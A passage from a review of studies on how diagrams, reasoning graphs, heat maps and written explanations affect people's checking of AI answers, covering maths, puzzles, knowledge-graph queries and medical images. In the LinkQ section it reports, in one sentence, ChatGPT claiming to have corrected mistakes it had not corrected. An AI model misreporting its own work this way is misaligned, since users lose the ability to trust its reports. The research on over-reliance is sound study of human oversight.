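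The reported statistics also contain mistakes. The paper gives the same result, H = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for accuracy, for locating the faulty step and for time in its overall tests. H measures how far the groups differ when all the participants are ranked together, and three outcomes are very unlikely to produce the same value. A significant result for time would be especially surprising, because the groups' average times were within 7 seconds of each other and times varied by about 40 seconds around those averages.

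One comparison with plain text has an impossible printed value, U = 300.8. The statistic counts how often a member of one group outscores a member of the other, with ties counting as half, so it must be a whole number or end in .5. These mistakes don't account for a 19-point gap in locating the faulty step, but they are a reason to recalculate the tests from the original data.

### How much the graph itself added

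The three new formats had several features that plain text lacked, any of which could have helped. They had separate panels for the problem and the explanation, a summary listing the key quantities, a distinct colour for each quantity throughout, and buttons for moving through the steps.

Stepped text had all these features but no diagram, and it produced much of the improvement. Compared with plain text, it raised accuracy by 7.1 points and success at locating faulty steps by 13.2 points, while the graph raised them by 12.1 and 19.1 points. The new formats did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy. The study therefore supports replacing a block of text with a better organised page, but it doesn't establish that the page needs a graph.

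Colour alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the colour coding came from Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which coloured facts made students accept more wrong answers. A better test would give the plain-text version the same panels, colours, summary and buttons, so that the two versions differed only in the graph.

The students' ratings were also inconclusive. The graph got the highest ratings for understanding, finding errors and overall satisfaction, pseudo-code for engagement, and stepped text for willingness to study maths with it in future. But each student had used only one format, so none of them compared the formats directly.

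The students could also have solved most of these problems themselves, since the problems were meant for children in primary and middle school. Zhou and colleagues compare their participants to code reviewers and argue that checking a solution is a different skill from producing one. But a student who can solve the mug problem will notice a plus sign in the wrong place. A graph may be much less useful to someone who doesn't know which operation is right.

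### The same argument as text and as a graph

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of the graph itself by giving people either a graph or a well-organised text with the same content. Two thirds of the AI's answers were right.

Their system, also called Graphionale, starts from a question and an answer. The model GPT-5.4 sets out the reasoning as an *argument map*, a network of statements that support or count against one another. The system then makes two versions:

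- In the graph, each box has only a few words, such as "5am–6am, walking toward, Statue of Liberty". Pointing at a box brings up the full sentence. Colours and line styles distinguish support from objections, and readers can open or close branches.
- The text version covers the same statements in full, with headings and bullet points.

The labels were short because ten people in an earlier session had complained that a graph full of sentences just repeated the text.

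In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 204 participants to the graph or the text, and to verbal or visual puzzles. In one verbal puzzle, people used a list of someone's activities to work out when that person could have gone to the park. In the visual puzzles, they chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Everyone answered 15 questions, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's reasoning, which led to a wrong answer on five of them.

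The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points, when people had the graph instead of the text.

| | All verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | −14.4 | −19.9 | +11 (calculated) |
| AI wrong, person's final answer right | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Right answers rejected | +3 (calculated) | +4 (calculated) | +18.6 |
| Verification accuracy | +3 (calculated) | +5.7 | −16.5 |

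The calculated figures follow from the published differences and the numbers of right and wrong answers, and are approximate.

On verbal puzzles, the graph reduced over-reliance, but only for the hard ones. This may be partly because people became more suspicious of the AI, since they also seem to have rejected slightly more of its right answers. But they also ended with the right answer more often when the AI was wrong, which suspicion alone can't explain unless they already had the right answer. Even on hard puzzles, the gain in overall accuracy was small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064).

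On visual puzzles, people with the graph did worse. They rejected many more right answers and corrected fewer wrong ones, on both easy and hard puzzles. Wang and colleagues think the graph suits verbal puzzles because each box is a logical step that the reader can check. To check a claim such as "the left-hand shapes go from medium to small to large", a reader has to look at the shapes, but the graph didn't link to them. Participants with the graph asked for highlights on the puzzle itself, as did more than a quarter of those with the text version who commented.

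Besides lines and boxes, the graph had shorter wording, colours, and branches that opened and closed, so these may partly explain the benefit on verbal puzzles.

People preferred whichever format gave them worse results. On verbal puzzles, where the graph helped them catch errors, they rated it 0.76 points lower than the text for satisfaction on a 7-point scale and said it took more effort. On visual puzzles, where the graph made their judgements worse, they rated it 0.74 points higher for satisfaction and 0.68 higher for helpfulness. They also spent less time on each visual puzzle, 28.2 seconds compared with 36.7.

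The verbal benefit also seems to depend on the reader. Among the half of participants who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, the graph reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 19.5 points. There was no reliable difference in the other half. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits the idea that a graph makes errors easier to find only for readers willing to follow its branches.

The errors were also fairly easy to see. The researchers had asked the model to justify wrong answers. Two people examined 60 of these justifications and found wrong conclusions in 50%, false evidence in 43% and missing evidence in 17%. Justifications of right answers had almost none of these faults. When a model reaches a wrong answer without being asked to defend one, its reasoning may contain fewer visible faults for a graph to reveal.

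### Long reasoning with automatic warnings

The reasoning that models write before hard answers can run to more than a hundred sentences, including false starts and corrections, so it is harder to fit on a screen than a seven-step maths solution. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that draws such reasoning as a diagram and marks the steps that may be wrong.

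In one of their examples, a model has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It says that the launch was in 1992, when it was actually in 1990, and then subtracts. ReasonDiag would handle this in four steps:

1. A language model splits the reasoning into sentences and picks out those with a claim that someone could check.
2. It identifies which earlier sentences each claim depends on. Here, the subtraction depends on the launch date.
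3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about the date. To test the logic, a language model translates each step into formal statements, and a separate program tests whether the step follows from its premises.
4. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws red arcs to later steps that depend on them. A second diagram groups the steps into sections. Clicking on a marked step gives the reason for the warning, and the original text scrolls to the same place.

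The subtraction 2025 − 1992 is correct arithmetic, but its result is wrong because it uses the wrong date. The arcs let a reader trace the result back to that date, while a list of errors would not show the link.

However, the warnings are unreliable. Chen and colleagues tested them on 13 pieces of reasoning in which people had labelled the errors. On average, the software caught 80.1% of the wrong sentences, but only 30.6% of its warnings were correct. When they asked GPT-5 directly whether each sentence was wrong, it caught fewer errors (65.8%), but a larger share of its warnings were correct (43.2%).

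Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a missed error would force the reader to search the whole text. But one false alarm can set off many others, and 44.48% of the false alarms spread from earlier steps. In one case, the fact-checking program confused a claim about sums of consecutive integers with a similar but different claim, and the software then marked 18 steps in a row as wrong. A reader who recognises the pattern can dismiss all 18 warnings by checking the first.

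Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two pieces of reasoning that contained errors. A mathematics student traced one wrong answer to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the system 6.25 for locating wrong steps, 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct, and 5.44 for how clearly it showed errors spreading. One participant complained that with many crossing lines, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

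These are opinions. The study didn't count the errors people caught or compare them with people who read the text alone. About seven in ten warnings were false, so a proper test would also have to count how often people reject a correct step because it is red.

A diagram like this can include only the reasoning that a company makes available. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries of their models' reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. ReasonDiag can also make a diagram from a summary, but with less detail. Neither the summary nor the full text necessarily shows how the model computed its answer.

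### Many answers in one graph

Graphs can also show how a model's answers vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a system that combines these answers into one graph. Each answer is a path from left to right, and paths meet where answers use the same word or similar ones. Words that appear in more answers are larger. In one example, a model wrote many short biographies of invented historical figures, and the graph made it obvious that most of the figures were named Elara.

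A reader could see from the graph that a single answer may not be typical of the model. But a tidy graph doesn't show that an answer is right, since a model that makes the same mistake every time would also produce one.

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list of the same answers in three online experiments, using descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game. Each participant used both displays. In the first experiment, people decided which of two sets of answers was more varied. The researchers had generated one set at a higher *temperature*, which makes a model's choice of words more random, and counted that set as the more varied. In the second, people answered questions about a single set, such as which name appeared most often. In the third, they answered specific questions about how the outputs of two prompts differed, such as which prompt had probably produced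 a given sentence.

| Task | People in the comparison | Accuracy with the graph, compared with the list | Time with the graph, compared with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set is more varied? | 36 | 12 points higher (p = 0.012) | 10.9 seconds less per question (p = 0.052) |
| Questions about one set | 26 | 5.7 points lower (p = 0.009) | About 1 minute more in total (p = 0.15) |
| Specific differences between two sets | 40 | 10 points lower (p = 0.002) | 58 seconds more in total (p = 0.12) |

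The graph was better for judging overall variety, and the list was better for details. This makes sense, because combining the answers brings out repeated words but makes any one answer harder to read. In all three experiments, participants tended to say the graph was better for understanding the range of answers, even though they were less accurate with it on two of the tasks.

The result for questions about one set is the least certain, because 18 of the 44 participants ran out of time with one of the displays and dropped out of the comparison. The sets in the second and third experiments had only 20 short answers each, few enough to read in full. A list might lose some of its advantage if each set had 200.

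But GROVE's graph works best when answers are short and similarly worded. When Reif and colleagues asked a model for varied stories about Seattle, the paths rarely met again after separating, and the graph was unreadable. GROVE therefore also lets people open the list of answers and click one to highlight its path. About 80% of participants liked the idea of combining the two displays, but the experiments tested them only separately.

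## Diagrams in a system for querying knowledge graphs

Readers can check a diagram of a maths solution box by box, which is probably why reasoning graphs helped students find errors. Other diagrams, including several in the research system LinkQ, show work that readers can't easily redo, such as a search through a huge database. LinkQ uses a language model to answer questions from a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as connections between things. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 14 people using LinkQ. Participants often trusted its wrong answers and gave the diagrams as a reason.

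### From a question to a query

Each fact in a knowledge graph consists of two items and the relation between them, as in "Novak Djokovic – place of birth – Belgrade". Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, has more than a hundred million *entities*, meaning people, places and other things. Each has an identifier, such as Q102427 for the Academy Award for Best Picture. To look up a fact, a user writes a query in a language called SPARQL with exactly the right identifiers and relations, which even experts find tedious.

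Language models can write SPARQL, but they tend to make up identifiers. As Li, Appleby and Suh (2024) report in *LinkQ*, ChatGPT wrote three queries in a row with wrong identifiers when they asked about gold medallists at the 2020 Summer Olympics, while stating that it had corrected its earlier mistakes. LinkQ therefore has the model look identifiers up. Suppose a user asks where the winner of the 2019 men's tournament at Wimbledon was born, a question from the 2025 study:

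1. *Refine the question.* If the question is vague, the model asks the user what they mean. This one is clear enough.
2. *Search the graph.* The model asks the software for entities with names like "Wimbledon 2019" and picks the men's singles from the matches. It then asks which relations that entity has and finds "winner". From the winner it can reach "place of birth".
3. *Write the query.* In simplified form, this has two lines: "2019 men's singles – winner – ?player" and "?player – place of birth – ?place". The question marks are blanks for the database to fill in.
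4. *Summarise the results.* The user runs the query, the database fills in Djokovic and Belgrade, and the model writes a short summary.

LinkQ takes its facts from the database rather than the model's memory, but its answers can still be wrong. The model may choose the wrong entity or relation, the database may lack the fact, or the summary may misdescribe the results. In a 2024 demonstration, the model used the identifier for Best Director instead of the one for Best Picture. When someone asked for the ten tallest mountains in the world, LinkQ listed mountains in the United States, probably because of a mix-up between feet and metres.

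Li and colleagues also tested LinkQ on 120 questions of five kinds. Averaged over the five kinds, LinkQ was right 77.5% of the time, while GPT-4 alone was right 27.5% of the time. LinkQ did worst on questions that combine two conditions, where it got 54.2% right. Users therefore have good reason to check LinkQ's answers, even though they can trust it more than GPT-4 alone.

### Five visual aids

Li and colleagues designed five visual aids with data scientists who work with knowledge graphs. The table shows what each would look like for the Wimbledon question. The last column is an inference from the design, not a finding of the study.

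| Aid | What the user sees | Errors it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| State diagram | The four stages above, with the current one lit up | A stage that fails or never finishes |
| Query editor | The query's code with comments, plus a generated explanation in the chat | Faulty code, if the user knows SPARQL |
| Entity table | The name and a short description for each identifier | A wrong entity, such as the women's tournament |
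| Query graph | Boxes for the tournament, player and place, joined by "winner" and "place of birth" | A wrong or missing connection |
| Results graph | The same boxes, with a table of results in place of each blank | A result attached to the wrong item |

The state diagram also shows smaller steps, such as searching for an entity. When a user points at a row in one table of the results graph, the other tables scroll to the matching row. This helps when a query returns many films and directors.

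LinkQ also shows the results in an ordinary table, with links to each entity's page. It marks anything the model has written with a caution icon, to warn users that it may be wrong.

Ordinary software draws the query graph from the query and fills the entity table with names from the database. The graph and table therefore accurately show what the database will look up, but the user still has to decide whether that is the right thing to look up.

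### How 14 practitioners checked the answers

All 14 participants had experience with both knowledge graphs and language models. Eight rated themselves as experts on knowledge graphs, two as familiar with them and four as having little experience. Most considered themselves experts on language models.

At the start of each session, the researchers warned participants that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong. They also demonstrated a question about Harry Potter that they knew would return unexpected results. Participants then spent about an hour asking questions and thinking aloud.

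Half the tasks used Wikidata. These included questions that LinkQ tended to get right, questions it tended to get wrong, and an open-ended task about what recent Best Picture winners had in common. The other half used BRON, a knowledge graph about cybersecurity. All the participants worked in that field, but only three had used BRON before.

People checked answers in several ways:

- Seven followed links to sources. For the Wimbledon question, people opened Djokovic's page, confirmed that he had won in 2019 and then looked up his birthplace.
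- Five cross-checked related facts. When LinkQ named Fergie as the member of the Black Eyed Peas who appeared in the film *Poseidon*, they looked up the band's members and the film's cast.
- Four accepted answers without checking. One said, "I don't really know whether it's right or not, but it says it is."

These numbers add up to more than 14, so at least one person did more than one of these things. They also don't show the rate of over-reliance, because Li and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers people saw or how many they accepted.

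People accepted answers without checking them more often with BRON, where they felt less able to judge the answers. But knowledge graph experts also spent longer examining queries with BRON. The unfamiliar data seems to have made some people more careful and others more willing to give up on checking.

Everyone preferred the ordinary table, and nobody used the results graph as their main view, though some thought the graph would look good in a presentation. The data scientists at the 2024 demonstration had already said they didn't need more pictures of the results.

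How people used the query graph depended on their experience. Experts studied it before running a query, and even some people who couldn't write SPARQL found it useful. People with little experience of knowledge graphs almost never looked at a query before running it, and some found the graph confusing. One would have been happy with just an answer and a source to click on. Those who distrusted language models still tried to check, but they relied on the entity table and the model's explanation instead of the graph.

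### Why wrong answers seemed right

In one case, LinkQ wrongly answered that *Gladiator* had won Best Picture in 2023. The participant asked, "isn't that movie old?" but then dismissed this doubt, remembering that a second *Gladiator* film had come out recently and suggesting that it might have won. The original film won in 2001, and the sequel came out in 2024, too late to win in 2023.

In another case, LinkQ wrongly returned no results for security vulnerabilities in Google Chrome. A participant thought this made sense because Chrome "probably has a lot of support". One might have expected someone who works in cybersecurity to doubt the result, since Google regularly fixes vulnerabilities in Chrome.

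An empty result is especially hard to check. It has no links to follow, and it may mean that no vulnerabilities exist, that the database doesn't list them, or that the query was wrong. Participants complained that LinkQ didn't explain empty results well enough for them to tell whether the database or the model was at fault.

Li and colleagues think the state diagram was probably the main cause of over-trust. It was also the participants' favourite aid, and they wanted one in every tool that uses a language model. One said it was "a lot more engaging than waiting for the query". But the diagram can only show that LinkQ is searching, because it lights up the same stages whether the model picks the right entity or the wrong one.

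Experts were more likely to be misled by the query graph. If it matched their idea of how the query should look, they generally believed the answer, even when it was wrong. Before running the query, one expert was certain that the answer would be correct.

A query can have the right shape and still contain an error. For example, if the model confuses Best Director with Best Picture, the boxes and lines may look as the expert expects, and only the label on one box is wrong. The query graph also can't show whether the database is missing facts.

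### Showing the process and showing the evidence

LinkQ's state diagram shows only *process*, meaning what the system did. A link to Djokovic's page provides *evidence*, which users can compare with the answer. The query graph also shows process, but users can find some errors by comparing the query with their question.

The more often a display looks the same for right and wrong answers, the less it should change a user's confidence. LinkQ's state diagram looks much the same in both cases, so if LinkQ is right 77.5% of the time, as in the test, a user who has seen the diagram run normally should still be about 77.5% confident in the answer.

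Suppose the query graph looks sensible for 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones (both figures are invented). Out of 100 answers, about 73.6 would be right and have a sensible-looking graph, and 13.5 would be wrong and have one. The chance that an answer with a sensible-looking graph is right is then 73.6/(73.6 + 13.5), or about 85%. Such a graph is some evidence that the answer is right, but an expert who is certain after seeing it is much too confident.

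Data analysts also tend to start with the AI's process. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) asked 22 analysts to check an AI's analyses using its code, its explanation and the data tables. In 41 of 52 checks, the analysts began by asking what the AI had done. They often turned to the data only after noticing a possible problem.

In one task, the AI had to select products made by Nivea. An analyst looked at the original data and saw that the AI had missed products listed under a separate brand, "Nivea Men". A description such as "select the products whose brand is Nivea" would look reasonable to anyone who hadn't seen the data.

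As with LinkQ, some analysts felt reassured when the AI's steps matched their own. But comparing steps can also expose errors. One analyst worked out the steps independently and realised that the AI had failed to calculate an average.

Displays of a system's steps are most useful when the user wants to know where something went wrong. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about what a coding agent had done, where it had made an error and why. The researchers conclude that a diagram of the agent's steps helped people answer more accurately and quickly than its ordinary text log did. But people who are asked to locate an error already know that there is one, whereas LinkQ's users first had to suspect that the answer was wrong.

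People may also value visible work for its own sake. *The Labor Illusion* describes five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, in which people sometimes preferred a site that showed signs of effort to one that gave the same results instantly. *Watching AI Think* (2026) reports something similar for chatbots that display their "thinking". Participants took the thinking time as a sign of effort, and those who used a chatbot designed to seem expert described more trust in its suggestions.

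### How much the diagrams contributed

The abstract of the 2025 study says that users tended to over-trust LinkQ because of its "helpful" visualisations, but the discussion says only that the visual aids "may have resulted in overconfidence". The more cautious claim fits the evidence better. Nobody used LinkQ without the diagrams, so the study can't show whether removing them would have led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

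Participants' comments while they worked are useful evidence of how they justified their trust, but people don't always know what influenced them. Most of those who were sceptical of language models also trusted LinkQ for a reason unrelated to diagrams, namely that its answers came from a database. One said they would never trust the same answer from ChatGPT.

The small sample came from two organisations. The participants worked in data science and had been warned about errors, and three had helped in the early stages of designing LinkQ. The general public might check less. The researchers developed LinkQ with GPT-4, which is now an old model. A current model would probably write fewer wrong queries, but users might then be less alert to the remaining errors.

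People can also trust answers too much without diagrams. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which five graduate students checked answers from a knowledge graph about food and disease, using only a chat window and two tables. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors, such as swapping chemicals' positive and negative associations with diseases. The students tended to read the answer first and then look for entries that supported it. One accepted an answer after checking "a couple of strings of information".

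A controlled experiment suggests that showing how an AI reached its answer can make people at least slightly more likely to agree with it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a relevant piece of information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they didn't see its reasoning and about 81.5% of the time when they did. Longer reasoning had no more effect than brief reasoning. The experiment didn't test diagrams like LinkQ's, and the rise in agreement doesn't show how many of the accepted answers were wrong.

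*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison closer to the one missing from the LinkQ study. Sixteen people used two versions of an AI agent for Excel. One made all its changes at once and summarised them. The other, called PISTA, paused at each step to show what it had done, along with the formula and the cells it affected, so it showed evidence as well as process.

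| Average per session | All at once | Step by step (PISTA) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Problems detected | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Detailed points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

People understood the agent's work significantly better with PISTA. The difference in the number of problems they detected was small, and the count includes problems that PISTA itself pointed out. Participants also said they trusted PISTA more. One "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work, so greater trust may cancel out some of the benefit of having more to check.

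To measure the effect of LinkQ's state diagram, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same answers with or without it, then compare how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. A third group could see the diagram, with the relevant database entries next to each answer.

### Proposed remedies

Li and colleagues recommend diagrams that challenge an answer as well as explaining it. They suggest several ways to do this:

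- Mark uncertain steps more prominently than with LinkQ's caution icons.
- Show other ways to interpret the question, including other queries and entities the model could have chosen. One participant wanted to see which entries named "Poseidon" the model had picked from.
- Show the raw numbers behind a count or total.
- When a query returns nothing, show similar entries from the database.

The last suggestion might have helped in the Chrome case, since a list of vulnerabilities in related software would have made an empty result look odd.

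Li and colleagues did not test any of these remedies. Marking uncertainty may not be enough. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones that had similar scores.

Lee and colleagues designed the VArify system partly in response to the LinkQ study. It first shows a summary and a graph of the facts it has retrieved. The answer appears only after the user ticks a box to confirm that they have checked these for errors. Users can also see other possible matches for each entity and choose a different one.

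Six food-science researchers tried VArify. One was surprised by how few results it gave for heart disease and found that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. The researcher chose the broader term from the list of alternatives and got more useful results. The same researcher doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source, and found that it described an experiment in which scientists had injected the curcumin.

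Delaying the answer worked less well. One person found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box they had to tick. A language model also writes the summary that appears first, so people may trust the summary instead of the answer.

This second study had no comparison group and no planted errors. Lee and colleagues say it doesn't show that VArify reduces over-reliance, and they call for a controlled experiment with planted errors. They also point out that VArify's design can't help when a relevant fact is missing from the results and the user doesn't already know it. The researcher who corrected the heart disease search already knew enough to expect more results.

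## Written explanations and heat maps for chest X-rays

Someone checking an AI's reading of a chest X-ray can see the image but needs training to interpret it. A heat map can highlight part of the image, and a sentence can describe the supposed finding. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested heat maps and written explanations, separately and combined, on 85 doctors and medical students. They also had specialists rate each explanation's accuracy, because a wrong diagnosis can come with an accurate description of the image.

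### Eighty X-rays and four kinds of help

The participants, mostly from the UK and Romania, had all learned to read chest X-rays. None were specialist radiologists, though some were training to be. Kayser and colleagues wanted people who knew enough to disagree with an AI but might still want its help.

Each person judged 80 X-rays, each with a few details about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. They answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays. Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four formats:

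- the AI's advice alone;
- the advice and a saliency map;
- the advice and a written explanation;
- the advice, a map and a written explanation.

The same image model produced all the advice, but the researchers told participants that each format came from a different AI so that their opinion of one wouldn't carry over to the next.

That model divides an X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each cell with 1,024 numbers, called features. It predicts findings from these features. A text generator then writes a sentence based on the features and the predicted finding. The generator was trained on explanations in real radiology reports, so its sentences read like a radiologist's. Because it starts from the predicted finding, its sentences tend to support that finding even when the prediction is wrong.

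The maps come from a common method called Grad-CAM. Let *A<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*) be the value of feature *k* in cell (*i*, *j*), and let *y* be the model's score for pneumonia. The method works out how much *y* would rise if the feature increased slightly in each cell, and averages this over all the cells to get a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*. The heat in each cell is then

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* *A<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*)).

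The map therefore shows which areas of the X-ray counted toward pneumonia, but not which features in those areas did. If the researchers applied the method to the 7 × 7 grid, as is usual, the map has only 49 cells for the whole chest.

### Accurate explanations of wrong advice

Three experienced radiologists examined 160 of the model's outputs and decided by majority vote whether the advice in each was right. They also rated the correctness of the heat map, the text and the two together from 1 to 7. The researchers chose the study's 80 outputs from these 160.

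Participants who thought the AI's advice was right rated how correctly the explanation explained it. Those who thought the advice was wrong rated how correctly the explanation picked out findings that would be relevant to it. For example, the AI might suggest pneumonia because of a pale patch at the base of the left lung when the cause is actually a partly collapsed lung. The explanation could still get a high rating, because the patch is real and would be relevant to pneumonia.

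Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and named the four possible combinations. They give one example of each:

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated explanation | *Revealing*: the AI suggested atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), and the poor explanation helped people notice the error | *Confusing*: the AI correctly suggested aspiration (food or fluid in the airways), but people did worse than with no explanation |
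| Higher-rated explanation | *Misleading*: the AI suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), and the explanation led people to agree | *Convincing*: the AI correctly suggested pneumonia, and people did well, especially with text |

Kayser and colleagues call an explanation "insightful" when it and the advice are both good (the convincing case) or both poor (the revealing case). They call it "deceptive" when one is good and the other is poor.

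The ratings are only moderately reliable. Agreement between pairs of radiologists about whether a finding was present ranged from 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had already dropped X-rays for which one radiologist said "not present" and another said "definitely present".

### What happened when the advice was wrong

Across all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. But when the advice was wrong, people with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people with both text and map, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with the map alone. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other formats.

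Adding a heat map to the text led to a gain of 7.3 points on wrong advice, but only 30% of the advice was wrong, so a loss of 3.1 points on right advice would cancel that gain. The map may have made people more willing to disagree with the advice without making them better at judging it.

When the AI's advice was right but its explanation was poor, people were 6.6 points more accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. They seem to have accepted a poor written explanation more readily than a poor heat map, which helped them because the advice was right.

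Kayser and colleagues write in their abstract that text leads to over-reliance, but the gaps of 7.3 and 6.2 points are between text and the formats with maps. For the misleading cases, they report that text made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than the advice alone did.

There were about 510 judgements of wrong advice for each format, so the difference between two formats has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The small number of X-rays is a greater weakness, because only 24 of the 80 had wrong advice and accuracy varied more between X-rays than between participants. There must be even fewer misleading cases, since explanations of wrong advice usually got low ratings.

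### When the explanation matched the advice

Text and map together did best when the explanation matched the advice. Kayser and colleagues estimate accuracy at 76.5% for text alone, and the other figures in this table are calculated from the differences they report.

| Explanation matched the advice | Accuracy | Lead of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 77.3% | 6.3 points |
| Map | 79.1% | 4.5 points |
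| Text | 76.5% | 7.1 points |
| Text and map | 83.6% | – |

When the explanation did not match, accuracy dropped by 4.9 points with maps and 3.9 points with the combination, though the second drop was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Kayser and colleagues conclude that people would have been better off with no explanation in such cases.

Each format had its own ratings, so an X-ray could count as matched for the heat map but not for the text. Part of the combination's lead in the table may therefore come from a different mix of X-rays, although the statistical model allows for some X-rays being harder than others.

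Kayser and colleagues made so many comparisons that a few would probably look significant by chance. They therefore also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets stricter limits on p-values to limit the share of false findings. Some effects were no longer significant, but the benefit of the combination in matched cases still was. The differences on wrong advice had weaker support even before the correction. Their p-values were reported only as below 0.05, compared with below 0.005 for the combination's lead over text and over the advice alone.

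A hospital can't choose to get only matched explanations. The researchers also picked cases to spread the ratings evenly, so the mix in the study is weak evidence of how often explanations match in practice. A hospital might hope for the 6.3-point gain if its system gave accurate explanations for right advice and visibly poor ones for wrong advice.

### Preferences and decision times

After the last X-ray, participants ranked the four supposed AIs.

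| | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 |
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 |
| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 |

Participants also thought the AI with maps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. They accepted more wrong advice with their favourite format than with maps.

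Specialists may value heat maps more. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said the heat map and the AI's confidence level were the most essential information. One said the map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw".

People took about 20% longer when the advice came with a written explanation and a heat map than when they saw the advice alone. Adding the map to the text took only 0.3 seconds more, which was not a significant difference.

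### Why adding a map might help

An inaccurate heat map may help people notice an AI's error. If the AI suggests pneumonia and the map highlights a shoulder, the reader has a reason to doubt the suggestion. The participants' ratings support this idea. When they had correctly disagreed with the AI, they found maps more useful the less accurate the maps were. This was not true of text. People probably find it harder to notice when a fluent sentence describes an opacity that isn't in the image.

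People who see both a written explanation and a heat map can also compare the two. If the text describes the left lung but the map marks the right, they can tell that something is wrong. Agreement between the text and the map might reassure them when the advice is right. Kayser and colleagues think participants combined the visual and written clues in this way, but did not observe them doing so.

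Or perhaps the map just made the AI seem less impressive, since people liked maps least. That could explain why they accepted wrong advice less often, but it fits the matched cases poorly. In most of those, the advice was probably right and the explanation good, so more suspicion would have lowered accuracy. Researchers could test these possibilities by giving some participants the text with a map made for a different X-ray.

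The text and the map also appeared side by side, with no link between words like "left lung" and a place on the image, so the experiment can't show whether a link would help. A link might make contradictions easier to spot, or it might make a wrong diagnosis more believable, as the coloured facts did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

The results may not carry over to today's chatbots either. The researchers built their small model for this one task, and it wrote in the brief style of a hospital report. A general model writes longer explanations, which may not depend on the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave a medical model questions about X-rays without the X-rays. It answered 55.3% correctly, beating two systems that were given the images. A heat map beside such an answer could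 be useful if it showed that the model had ignored the lungs, but nobody in these studies tested that.

### Later experiments with doctors and the public

Later experiments have compared written explanations with other formats, but none of those described here showed people text and a heat map together. In the closest, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, ten of which the AI classified correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats. GPT-4V wrote the text to explain predictions made by a separate image model.

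| Change in accuracy with the AI's help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

As with the X-rays, written explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. The loss on wrong predictions was significantly larger with text than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035). In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. GPT-4V's explanations rarely included made-up features, but they often cited features that were ambiguous or only partly present.

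Text came out best overall because the AI was right so often. If *m* is the share of predictions that are right, text beats the prediction alone when

13.4*m* − 21.1(1 − *m*) > 8.6*m* − 14.6(1 − *m*), or *m* > 6.5/11.3 ≈ 0.58.

If the AI were right 70% of the time, as in the X-ray study, the same changes would give an overall gain of about 3 points with text, 2 with heat maps and 1.6 with the prediction alone. Differences that small are hard to detect, which may be why Kayser and colleagues found no overall difference.

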